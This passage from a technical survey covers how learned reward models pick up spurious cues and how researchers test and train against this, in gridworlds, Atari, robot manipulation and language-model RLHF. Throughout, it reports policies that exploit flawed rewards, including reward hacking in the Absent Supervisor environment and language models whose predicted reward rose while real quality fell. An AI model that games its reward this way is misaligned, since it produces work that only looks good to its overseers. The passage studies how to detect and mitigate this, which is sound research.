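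McKinney and colleagues show this in a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms, where the true reward is for staying in the inside room. The first agent usually stayed inside, so the labels covered little of the outside room, and the reward model gave some squares there spuriously high rewards. Of the new policies trained on this model, about as many did better than the first agent as did substantially worse, and some earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first agent. The networks made different errors outside, so averaging reduced the spuriously high rewards. It would not remove an error that all five shared, such as reliance on a cue that predicts the labels in every training set.

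More recent results are mixed. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used preferences to learn a correction to a flawed hand-written reward. Each round compared whole trajectories from the current policy with trajectories from a reference policy. New policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards came close to the best achievable return in simulations of traffic control, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. Training for longer than in the repair rounds gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but the insulin policy eventually deteriorated. The researchers advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

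Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method compares new trajectories with a fixed reference, much as most of Tien and colleagues' new labels did, so this kind of pairing can work. But the method also uses a special loss that mostly lowers the reward of the worse trajectory and leaves the better one's reward unchanged. With the ordinary preference loss, the results were less stable and worse on average. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested Christiano and colleagues' approach, which learns the whole reward from labels collected during training. In several tasks, its performance oscillated or declined as labels accumulated, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in the policy. Fresh labels are therefore not always enough outside Atari.

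*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a reward model that learns from a flawed reward signal early in training and is then frozen. Over ten runs per environment, the frozen model was sufficient where the early data already captured the true reward, but it led to reward hacking and collapse in the Absent Supervisor environment. Freezing was necessary in this set-up because a model that kept learning would have learned the flawed signal's bonus for bad behaviour. Continued labelling helps only if the labels mark that behaviour as bad.

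The same divergence between predicted reward and quality still occurs in language models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained on the reward model alone, the predicted reward kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. As a remedy, they had a language model periodically examine recent responses and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. With these penalties, training could continue for longer and gave better benchmark results. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits already discovered.

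## Inspecting and testing a reward model for spurious cues

Training a policy can reveal that a reward model relies on a spurious cue, but it takes a lot of time and compute. Researchers can first run tests that need less of both. The table lists the main ones, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen data | Whether the model fits behaviour like the training data | Which inputs the model uses |
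| Saliency map | Which parts of the input affect the output | How the model uses them |
| Edited input | Whether one particular change alters the output | Whether a policy would behave differently |
| Changed environment | Whether the model still ranks behaviour correctly when cue and task separate | Cues that the change leaves in place |
| Policy trained on the model, judged by both rewards | Whether the learned reward leads to bad behaviour | Which input is to blame, and what would happen elsewhere |

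### Accuracy on unseen data

A model that relies on a cue can still do well on unseen data from the same source, as the Reacher model did. Even when the test set includes counterexamples, an average can hide them. Luo and colleagues show how this happened with Robometer, the model that could not tell one drawer from another. Let A be the probability that a random success scores above a random failure. If a share λ of the failures involve the wrong drawer, then

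A = λ · A_wrong + (1 − λ) · A_other

The initial policy failed 424 times and opened the wrong drawer in 72 of those failures, so λ is 0.17. With A_wrong at 0.54 and A_other at 0.91, A is 0.85. If every wrong-drawer failure had scored above every success, A would still have been 0.76.

A test set can instead focus on cases where the usual cues don't match the state of the task. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) labelled which task conditions held at each moment in 1,117 videos of real robots. In some videos the robot makes a wiping motion with an empty gripper, puts an object in the wrong place, or finishes a step and then undoes it. They tested whether the scores of 27 models rose and fell at the right times.

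None of the models tracked falls reliably. The published figures imply that about 90 percent of the changes were rises, so a program that always answered "rising" would be right that often. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 86.5 percent of the time when it compared two frames at a time. When it received the frames as a sequence, 74 percent of the falls it reported were real, but it missed 76 percent of all falls. General-purpose models noticed dropped objects fairly well, but after an object was placed in the wrong spot, they reported a fall barely more often than at any other time.

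These are natural recordings, so a failed attempt differs from a successful one in many ways. A poor result shows that a model relies on something other than the task, but not which cue.

### Saliency maps as a source of guesses

Saliency maps are useful for finding possible spurious cues. They highlighted the score display in Seaquest and joint speed in Reacher. But the results can depend on the type of map. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied agents playing a modified Pong and found that blurring and gradient maps attributed more importance to the agent's displayed score than another family of maps did. The paper suggests that blurring and gradient maps are less sharp, so they attribute some of the paddle's importance to the score when the paddle is near it.

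A map of the wrong network can also mislead researchers. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares maps of two predictions for the same game state. The map for expected future reward highlighted the scoreboard, while the map for immediate reward highlighted areas near the action. A researcher who saw only the first map might wrongly conclude that the prediction of immediate reward depended on the score.

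Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain the behaviour of game-playing agents. Only three of the 46 claims in those papers came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some explanations themselves, using a version of the Atari games whose state a program can change.

One test used Amidar, a maze game in which the player must travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent had learned to associate a rising score with reward, or perhaps it used the score to look up the next move in a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways:

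- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

These changes made the agent play worse to varying degrees, usually because it died early. But the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. For the maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in points earned and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

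The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, since changing it hurt the agent's play, but they gave almost no indication of which changes would do the most damage. The Amidar study concerns a policy, but a map of a reward model has the same limit because it also measures how sensitive an output is to part of the image, not what the network computes from that part.

### Three edited inputs in a gridworld

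Michaud and colleagues used counterfactual inputs, which are edited by hand, to test a guess that came from a saliency map. In their gridworld, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 greyscale image and earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The goal appears at random in either the top left or the bottom right at the start of each episode. The reward model received the images before and after each move and learned from an expert's play by regression on the true reward.

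The true rule requires both images. The agent hides the goal when it covers it, so the game's program has to look up the goal's position in the earlier image. But the gradient map showed that the model depended mainly on the later image. The researchers guessed that the model had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in the later image and 1 otherwise. This rule agrees with the true one throughout training, because the goal only disappears when the agent reaches it.

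To test this, they made three transitions that could not occur in the training environment.

| Edited transition | True reward | Guessed rule | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, and the agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | Large negative number |

The first two results match the guess, but the third shows that it needed refining, because the output kept falling as visible goals were added. The researchers concluded that the model penalised visible goals instead of rewarding the agent for reaching one. A saliency map could not have revealed this, since it shows only where the model is sensitive.

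Next, they put the model in a changed environment with a goal in both corners. Its outputs were wrong almost everywhere. It gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and a slightly negative number otherwise. Yet policies trained on these outputs earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

### When a changed output changes behaviour

The policy succeeded because reaching a goal was still the best option. Suppose the reward model gives 0 at a goal and −0.1 elsewhere. The agent then avoids further penalties by getting to a goal quickly and, if the episode doesn't end there, staying.

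A large change in a reward can have less effect on an agent's behavior than a small one. Suppose an agent can choose among three places with rewards of 1.00, 0.99 and 0. Doubling every reward changes the first by a full point, but the agent still chooses the same place. Swapping the first two rewards changes each by only 0.01, but the agent now chooses the second place. The doubling shows up as the bigger change in saliency maps and tests with edited inputs. EPIC distance is unaffected by changes of scale, but researchers need the true reward to calculate it.

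Michaud and colleagues also describe an environment in which their gridworld model would fail. Suppose the grid contained an object that removed every goal block when the agent reached it. With no goal in view, the model would output its highest reward, so training would teach the agent to go to the object and earn a true return of zero. The policy's success in the two-goal world did not reveal this flaw, because nothing in that world could make both goals disappear.

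### A test plan for the Seaquest score

The same method could show how the Seaquest model uses the score display. The plan below is for a hypothetical experiment.

A researcher would start with stacks of four frames from real play. In some stacks, the player has just killed a shark and the score changes in the newest frame. In others, nothing happens. A program then pastes digits from other frames into the score area. The table shows the outputs to expect from four possible models.

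| Stack of frames | Detects any change in the digits | Reads an increase in the score | Recognises the event | Needs both the event and a change in the digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event, score rises (unedited) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Event, score held still | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No event, score rises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No event, score falls | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No event, same wrong number in all four frames | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

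Holding the score still shows whether the model needs the display, and changing the score when nothing has happened shows whether the display alone is enough. Lowering the score in the second test also distinguishes a model that reads numbers from one that only detects changed pixels. In the last row, any output other than 0 would suggest that the model uses a property of the number itself, such as how many digits it has. If the output were about 0.5 both when the score was held still and when it changed without an event, the model would probably be splitting the reward between score and event.

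The results of Michaud and colleagues already make the third column unlikely. They removed the display completely, whereas copied digits keep it looking normal.

The edits still need a control, because an event in Seaquest never occurs without a change in the score, and an event paired with an unchanged score might itself disturb the network. The researcher could make a similar-sized change to an empty patch of sea and check that the output stays the same. It is also best to edit the full-size frame before shrinking it, so that the new digits have the same blurred edges as real ones. Testing several hundred stacks would show whether the result holds in general or only for a few frames.

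Atrey and colleagues provide useful terms for such problems. A "distortion", such as blurring, changes pixels without changing the state of the game, and may produce an image for which the network's output has little meaning. A "fat-hand" intervention changes something relevant besides its intended target. For example, moving the player's submarine to test whether position matters would also change its distance from every shark.

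*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) extends the idea from single inputs to whole trajectories.

### Edited instructions and images for robots

Researchers can easily edit a reward model's input by changing the language instruction. Luo and colleagues took recordings of 3,584 attempts to open the middle drawer and had Robometer score the same images again with different instructions.

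| Instruction | Score when the middle drawer was opened | Score when only the upper drawer was opened |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last row shows that Robometer does use the instruction, because naming an unrelated task reduces both scores to almost nothing. The second row shows that it does not connect the word "top" with the top drawer. A second model, RoboReward-8B, made the same mistake. When the instruction named the top drawer, it scored the middle drawer 4.91 and the top one 4.83 on a scale of 1 to 5.

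The researchers also tested their image edit, which puts unnamed objects back in place, on a task where the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. Policies trained on the edited images never stacked the decoy in 128 trials. As a control, the researchers re-rendered the final scene without moving anything. The three policies trained on those images stacked the decoy 47 to 91 times, so re-rendering alone did not fix the problem.

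Other studies edit images to test general robustness. *RARM* (2026) adds glare, a green tint, a black box or a change of perspective to one successful recording, and finds that its reward model still produces a coherent progress curve. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds random noise to images and reports that the average accuracy of its best reward model falls from 0.83 to 0.81 and then 0.75 as the noise increases. These tests matter for robots that work in changing light, but they provide little evidence about spurious cues, because a model that only counted frames would give a perfect progress curve for a successful recording with or without glare.

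*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) makes more targeted edits. It adds or removes objects unrelated to the task, so the correct progress value stays the same. Its rules require plausible lighting and shadows and forbid new objects next to the gripper or the target, which reduces the risk of a fat-hand edit (one that changes more than the intended cue).

### Environments that reverse the cue

Editing one image at a time becomes impractical when a cue runs through a whole recording, but a simulator can generate new behaviour in which the cue conflicts with the task. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* does this with two cubes of different sizes and colours. The robot must always handle the larger cube, which has the same colour throughout each task during training. The researchers then swap the colours for the test.

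The table gives the accuracy of ordinary preference models, each trained on one task. The researchers trained one set on camera images and another on the simulator's numerical state.

| Task | Images, same colours | Images, swapped | Numerical state, same colours | Numerical state, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% | 98% | 54% |
| Push | 100% | 61% | 100% | 99% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 100% | 83% |
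| Pull | 100% | 5% | 100% | 87% |

After the swap, a model that used only size would score 100 percent, one that guessed would score 50 percent, and one that used only colour would score zero. The Pull model trained on images therefore relied almost entirely on colour, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test was perfect. If colours had been assigned at random instead, a model that relied on colour would have scored about 50 percent, making it hard to distinguish from one that had learned nothing.

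Background colour had a similar effect in two other tasks. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds that had accompanied good and bad behaviour, accuracy fell to 23 percent in one task and 11 percent in the other.

Chen and colleagues tested trained policies in changed environments. In three of their grid tasks, the training environment follows a misleading pattern 90 percent of the time. For example, the key that the agent must fetch is usually yellow in training but can be any colour in the test environment. Policies trained with ordinary preference learning had an average return of 10.6 in the key task but only 1.6 in a task where the agent had to find a particular door. The door task may be harder, since all four methods in the study did badly on it. Measuring the cue's effect requires comparing returns from the original and changed environments.

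Changing the environment also tests only the cue that the researcher thought to change. A model that passes the colour swap could still depend on the position of the cubes.

### Predicting what training will encourage

Robometer turned out to depend on position in the stacking task. Luo and colleagues used this to predict a policy's mistakes before training it. If a penalty of strength λ keeps the policy close to its starting point, then at first

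change in log frequency of an outcome ≈ (mean reward of the outcome − mean reward of the attempts it competes with) / λ

An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the attempts it can replace, even if successes score higher. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure scored almost as high as a success and can replace any other attempt, so both outcomes should become more common at nearly the same rate.

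In the stacking task, the initial policy chose a cube by its position, so a decoy stack mainly competed with a correct stack from the other position. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, so the researchers predicted that training would encourage mistakes only when the decoy was in that position.

| Task and reward | Mean score of wrong-object attempts | Mean score of competing attempts | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
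|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer on edited images | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |

The rule gave the right answer in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions were made before training. It needs 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. If there is no simulator, a person can label the attempts by watching videos.

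This check works only if someone names the mistake in advance and the initial policy makes it often enough to give a reliable average. The check would not have caught the spinning arm in Reacher if the arm never spun before training.

### A policy judged by both rewards

Only training a policy on the learned reward can reveal behaviour that nobody anticipated. In the final test, which Tien and colleagues used, a learned reward fails if it rates a bad policy above one trained on the true reward.

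By that standard, Robometer failed the drawer test even though training on it increased success. The average score it gave rose by 0.137 for policies trained on Robometer, but by only 0.062 for the better policies trained on the simulator's measure of completion.

In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) trained a policy for real robots to stack cups, using Robometer's progress scores and a person's judgement of whether each attempt had succeeded. The policy's success rate fell from 45 to 5 percent over 20 trials. In a recording of another policy doing the same task, Robometer had scored progress at about 0.5 before any cup moved, because some cups were already stacked. The human judgements evidently did not make up for the misleading progress scores.

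Tests on recordings also predicted the results of training only loosely. In a pouring task, the original Robometer gave a failed attempt a score of 0.77, apparently because the cup had moved, while people had given it 0.4. A version trained further on simulated failures gave that recording a similar score to the original's. Yet policies trained with the new version succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the original. One recording and 20 trials are small samples, but the result is a reason not to reject a reward model because of a few bad scores.

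## Training methods that steer a reward model towards the right features

Masking the score, shuffling frames and rewinding videos all require the designer to know what the spurious cue is. Continued labelling doesn't require this knowledge, but people have to keep labelling for as long as the policy trains. Designers can also collect more information with the original data, so that fewer incorrect reward functions fit the data. Researchers have used written reasons, lists of relevant features, carefully chosen comparisons and recordings from several demonstrators.

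### Written reasons

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* describes ReCouPLe, a method that uses a labeller's written reason in the preference loss. A trainable encoder turns a trajectory into a list of numbers, φ. A frozen language model turns the task description into a list of the same length, θ, and the reason into another, ψ. The reward is the dot product φ · θ, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.

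ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along ψ and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ_reason = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward in the same way, into r_reason and r_rest. If a person prefers A to B, the loss is

loss = −log P_reason(A preferred to B) + λ · (r_rest(A) − r_rest(B))² + size penalty

P_reason is the Bradley-Terry probability calculated from r_reason alone. The squared term pushes r_rest towards the same value for both clips. The size penalty applies when r_reason makes up more than a set share of the reward, which keeps the encoder from moving everything into r_reason.

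Suppose clip A shows a robot lifting a large red cube, clip B shows it lifting a small blue one, and the model's total reward is 2 higher for A. The ordinary preference loss is 0.13 whether the difference comes from r_reason or r_rest. With λ = 1 and no size penalty, ReCouPLe's loss is also 0.13 if the whole difference is in r_reason, but 4.69 if it is in r_rest. A looser version of the loss allows r_rest to differ between the clips as long as r_reason differs more.

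Reward models for language models have the same problem with response length and style. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also splits the network's internal representation into two parts. One part predicts the reward, and the other is meant for attributes such as length and flattery. The method trains this second part to be useless for predicting preferences.

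ReCouPLe's formulas do not tie ψ to the size of the cube. The encoder starts untrained, so it could fit every label by learning to place colour along ψ. A second task with the same reason and the opposite colours makes this harder. In the cube experiments, the robot must always handle the larger cube, which was red in Pick and Pull but blue in Place and Push. An encoder that places redness along ψ then gets half the tasks wrong, unless it also learns to recognise the task.

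The table gives accuracy on camera images after the researchers swapped the colours. The fourth column gives results for training with a separate loss for the reason, which still lets the rest of the reward depend on colour.

| Task | Plain preferences, one task | Plain preferences, four tasks | Separate loss for the reason, four tasks | ReCouPLe, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 17% | 53% | 81% | 96% |
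| Push | 61% | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| Place | 46% | 83% | 95% | 100% |
| Pull | 5% | 59% | 83% | 98% |

Training on four tasks with different colours, without any reasons, accounts for a large part of the improvement. Every experiment with a swapped cue combined tasks in which the cue pointed in opposite directions, so there is no evidence that a reason helps when the cue never changes. The task description already mentioned the larger cube, but this alone did not prevent the confusion.

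Reasons helped less when the input was the simulator's numerical state. Over the four tasks, average accuracy after the swap was 88 percent with ReCouPLe and 86 percent with plain preferences. The gap was wider with only Pick and Place, where accuracy was 88 percent with ReCouPLe and 71 percent with plain preferences. Most of that gain depended on the squared term, without which accuracy fell to 73 percent.

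People would not need to explain every answer. Accuracy on Pick after the swap was 78 percent when a quarter of the Pick and Place comparisons came with a reason, and 82 percent when all of them did. A model trained on Pick alone without reasons reached 54 percent. Replacing the single reason with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy to 87 percent, even though some paraphrases mentioned the colour, as in "red cube is larger".

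In the test with swapped backgrounds, a program chose among four or five reasons per task. The looser version of the loss did best, with 79 and 90 percent accuracy on the two tasks, compared with 71 and 76 percent for the strict version and 37 and 23 percent for plain preferences. The clips in a pair differed in more ways than the stated reason covered, and the strict version penalises all the other differences.

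The main objection to ReCouPLe is that people's reasons can be wrong or incomplete. In these experiments, a program wrote all the reasons, and each one named something that raised the true reward or probably did. If a person prefers a movement because it was gentle but writes that it was faster, the loss trains the model to attribute the choice to speed and, in the strict version, to ignore gentleness. Nobody has yet measured how many such mistakes ReCouPLe tolerates.

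### Reasons from real people

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) collected reasons from people who compared videos of a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. GPT-4 matched each reason to a list of three features (distance to the goal, distance to people and speed) and judged whether the person approved and whether the feature's value was high or low. If somebody liked that the robot kept its distance from people, a program found the stretch of the preferred clip where that distance was greatest. An extra term in the loss was meant to raise the reward for such a stretch, or lower it if the person had disliked the behaviour.

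Participants gave a reason for 61 percent of their preferences. Judged against a human reader, GPT-4 identified the right features 86 percent of the time, but in about 12 percent of cases it named a feature that the participant had not mentioned. With 400 comparisons each, the policy trained on preferences and reasons reached a reward of just above 0.8, while the one trained on preferences alone reached about 0.6.

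In two simulated robot tasks, the method learned faster from 200 comparisons than plain preference learning did from 400. A program supplied the reasons by monitoring forward speed for the running cheetah and the distance from fingertip to target for Reacher. These are the main terms of the true rewards, so the highlighted moments nearly revealed what the model was supposed to learn. Holk and colleagues present the method as a remedy for causal confusion, but they did not test it with a cue that diverges from the task. The gains may simply come from the extra information in each comparison.

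### Features that people name as relevant

Researchers can also use a person's reason for a choice to create new comparisons. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) assume that a person who explains a choice mentions the features that matter and leaves out the ones that don't. In their main example, people choose mushrooms by six features, including colour, weight and smell.

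Suppose mushroom A scores 2 for both colour and weight, and mushroom B scores 0 for both. A person prefers A and mentions only its colour. The program swaps the two mushrooms' weight scores and keeps the label that A is preferred.

| Pair | A (colour, weight) | B (colour, weight) | Loss, reward for colour | Loss, reward for weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Weights swapped | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

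The swapped pair distinguishes between two rewards that the original pair could not, and nobody had to find mushrooms with those features. With five unmentioned features, the program can create up to 31 new pairs from one answer. It swaps only values that occur in the pair, so if someone doesn't mention smell because both mushrooms smell the same, the new pairs add no false information about smell.

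The full method also collects judgments of which mushroom is better on each feature and adds a Bradley-Terry loss for them. In simulations, it needed fewer examples to learn an accurate reward than training on plain comparisons did, especially when only one feature mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task where people wrote descriptions and GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from them.

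Peng and colleagues then tested the mushroom task on 36 people in three groups of 12. The group that used the full method took no significantly longer than the group that only compared mushrooms. Oddly, people who compared individual features but gave no description did take longer, which suggests that the groups were too small to measure effort reliably. The participants also had the unusual advantage of knowing exactly which features mattered, because they received the reward function and learned to calculate each mushroom's score.

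The method requires that a program can swap features independently and that the reward is a sum over features. A camera image is not already divided into features, and the reward for scratching an itch is not a sum, because contact and movement count only when they occur together. If a person forgets to mention a feature that matters, the swapped pairs will be labeled incorrectly.

### Relevance masks from a language model

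*Masked IRL* applies relevance to demonstrations. A robot arm has to carry a mug past a person and a laptop, and each demonstration comes with an instruction such as staying away from the laptop. The state has 19 numbers. A language model marks each number j as relevant (m_j = 1) or irrelevant (m_j = 0) to the instruction. The loss is

loss = demonstration loss + λ · Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s with noise added to input j) − r(s)|

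The sum penalises any change in the reward when a program adds noise to an input marked as irrelevant. The noise is a random number between 0 and 1, so a reward that gives that input a weight of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum on average.

Deleting the inputs marked irrelevant would be simpler than using the penalty, but the model could not recover if the mask was wrong. With perfect masks, both deletion and the penalty did better than giving the model the instruction but no mask. With masks from the language model, deletion did poorly, but the penalty still worked. On average, the model without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the one trained with the penalty.

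Mask quality depends on the instruction. The table covers six simple preferences, each about the distance to one object. "Vague" instructions leave out either the object, as in "stay close", or what to do about it.

| Instruction | Inputs marked relevant that really were | Relevant inputs that the mask included |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by a language model | 71% | 88% |

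Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the inputs marked as relevant were irrelevant, and the penalty does not reduce the reward's reliance on those. To clarify a vague instruction, a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the arm detoured around the laptop, "stay away" probably refers to the laptop. These clarifications were right 76 percent of the time.

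The researchers also trained the model on demonstrations of people guiding a real arm. When the learned reward was used to choose among recorded trajectories, the gap between its choices and the best trajectory was 45 percent smaller than for the model without masks, and 59 percent smaller with perfect masks. The rewards also changed less when the researchers disturbed irrelevant inputs, but this is weaker evidence because the loss directly trains the model to do that.

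A mask specifies which inputs matter but not how to use them, so it does not help when a model uses a causal input in the wrong form, as in Feeding.

Eye tracking can provide similar guidance for images. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) added a loss to T-REX that compares a map of where people look in an Atari game, g, with a map of activity in the reward network's last convolutional layer, f. Both maps add up to 1 over the image, and the loss is Σ g · log(g / f). If people look only at the ball and 1 percent of the network's activity is there, the loss is 4.6. It falls to 0.69 once half the activity is there, even if the other half is on the score display. The loss is therefore much better at making a network respond to a ball it had mostly ignored than at removing the last of its reliance on the score.

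The added loss improved T-REX's results by an average of 390 percent over 20 games. A few games with low starting scores can dominate such an average, and better play does not show that the reward model stopped relying on a spurious cue. *GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze to counter causal confusion in imitation learning, without a reward model.

### Comparisons that separate two rewards

These additions are unnecessary if the comparisons include cases where the cue and the cause don't match. In Chen and colleagues' water-carrying tasks, for example, still water is the spurious cue. One possible reward gives 1 for each step at the goal, and another gives 1 for each step with still water.

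| Trajectory | Steps at the goal | Steps with still water |
|---|---|---|
| P: reaches the goal early and stops | 4 | 4 |
| Q: reaches the goal late and stops | 2 | 2 |
| R: stops at once in an empty square | 0 | 10 |

Both rewards predict that a person will prefer P to Q with probability 0.88, so the person's answer does not help determine which reward is right. The predicted probability that the person will prefer P to R is 0.98 under the goal reward and 0.002 under the still-water reward. If the two rewards seemed equally likely before and the person chooses P over R, the probability that the still-water reward is right falls to about 0.3 percent.

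A program can look for such pairs by calculating information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward from an answer. In this example, comparing P and Q has a gain of zero, while comparing P and R has a gain of 0.92 bits. The maximum gain is 1 bit when there are two possible rewards.

Chen and colleagues use this measure in a method called IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), which selects whole trajectories instead of pairs. Its reward model is a network with a probability distribution over its weights, so the program can draw ten plausible rewards and see where they disagree. The program then proceeds as follows:

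1. It picks the trajectory whose place in a ranking would be most informative.
2. A person compares this trajectory with a few already in the ranking until the program has found its place.
3. The program derives labels for the new trajectory against all the others in the ranking.

When the ranking holds 30 trajectories, about five answers are enough to place a new one, and the program then has a label comparing the new trajectory with each of the 30.

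Each method received the same number of answers, 300 in four tasks and 600 in the two harder ones. IMPEC used half or a third of them for ranking and the rest for random pairs. The table gives average returns over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives the p-value for IMPEC doing better than random pairs.

| Task | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by information gain | IMPEC | p-value |
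|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, empty grid | 12.9 (8.2) | 7.3 (10.0) | 18.1 (2.2) | 0.10 |
| Water, obstacles | 7.2 (6.6) | 5.3 (6.8) | 11.8 (2.8) | 0.09 |
| Water, lava | 8.7 (12.8) | 13.3 (8.4) | 17.7 (2.0) | 0.08 |
| Goal usually in one place | 3.5 (1.3) | 3.6 (1.5) | 7.2 (2.2) | 0.01 |
| Key usually yellow | 10.6 (2.9) | 9.9 (2.5) | 11.5 (1.2) | 0.26 |
| Door usually in one wall | 1.6 (0.3) | 1.6 (0.5) | 1.7 (0.5) | 0.37 |

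IMPEC's advantage is large in the first four tasks, but only one of the differences is significant at the 5 percent level. In a separate experiment with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and learning from random pairs failed six times, which is weak evidence of a difference at best (p = 0.08). Choosing informative pairs without ranking also failed six times, so the ranking seems to matter more than the choice of pairs. Ordinary preference learning became about as consistent with 1,500 random pairs as IMPEC was with 300 answers, but some runs still failed with 900 pairs.

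The method can select only from existing recordings. The researchers took theirs from an expert, a half-trained agent and an almost random one, so some trajectories like R were probably available. If every recorded agent had walked to the goal and stopped, no question about those recordings could separate the two rewards. That would require new recordings, such as those made when labelling continues during training. The ten plausible rewards must also differ in how they treat the cue. If all ten rewarded still water, the program would have no basis for selecting a question about it.

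### Data from several demonstrators

A cue may also give itself away by being more reliable in some recordings than in others. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrators share a goal but pursue it in different ways. Ordinary training pools their recordings, whereas this method calculates a separate loss L_e for each source e. It then multiplies the reward by a number w and measures how each loss changes as w moves away from 1:

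penalty = λ · Σ_e (dL_e/dw at w = 1)²

The penalty is zero only if making the reward larger or smaller would not improve the fit to any single source. Suppose a classifier has to use one feature to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, with recordings from two demonstrators.

| Feature | Right for demonstrator 1 | Right for demonstrator 2 | Total loss | Penalty with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
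| Cause | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cue that varies | 95% | 75% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Cue that never varies | 85% | 85% | 0.85 | 0 |

Without the penalty, training favours either cue over the cause because relying on the cue gives a lower loss. Once λ is above about 2.6, training favours the cause over the cue that varies. No value of λ makes training favour the cause over the cue that never varies, because the penalty does not distinguish between the two. Demonstrators who all work in the same room with the same camera could easily share such a cue.

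Ovinnikov and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking robots. They took ten demonstrations per robot from a trained policy, adding noise to some of the policy's actions so that the demonstrations differed. After learning a reward, they changed the robot's mass and trained a new policy from scratch. The table gives true returns for rewards learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, averaged over five runs. One column gives results for comparison from a general penalty that keeps the reward from changing sharply between similar inputs.

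| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty worked far better than no penalty for most robots, but in Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah the smoothness penalty gave most or all of the same gain without using the differences between demonstrations. Humanoid is the clearest evidence for the invariance penalty, because the smoothness penalty made the result worse there. In Ant, the difference between the two penalties may be due to chance, because the standard deviations were large (1,583 with the smoothness penalty and 935 with the invariance penalty).

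The best λ also varied between robots, and the researchers chose it separately for each. A designer without the true reward could not choose it directly. Changing the robot's mass tests whether a reward still works under new physics, but the experiment contained no known spurious cue, so it cannot show that the penalty removed one.
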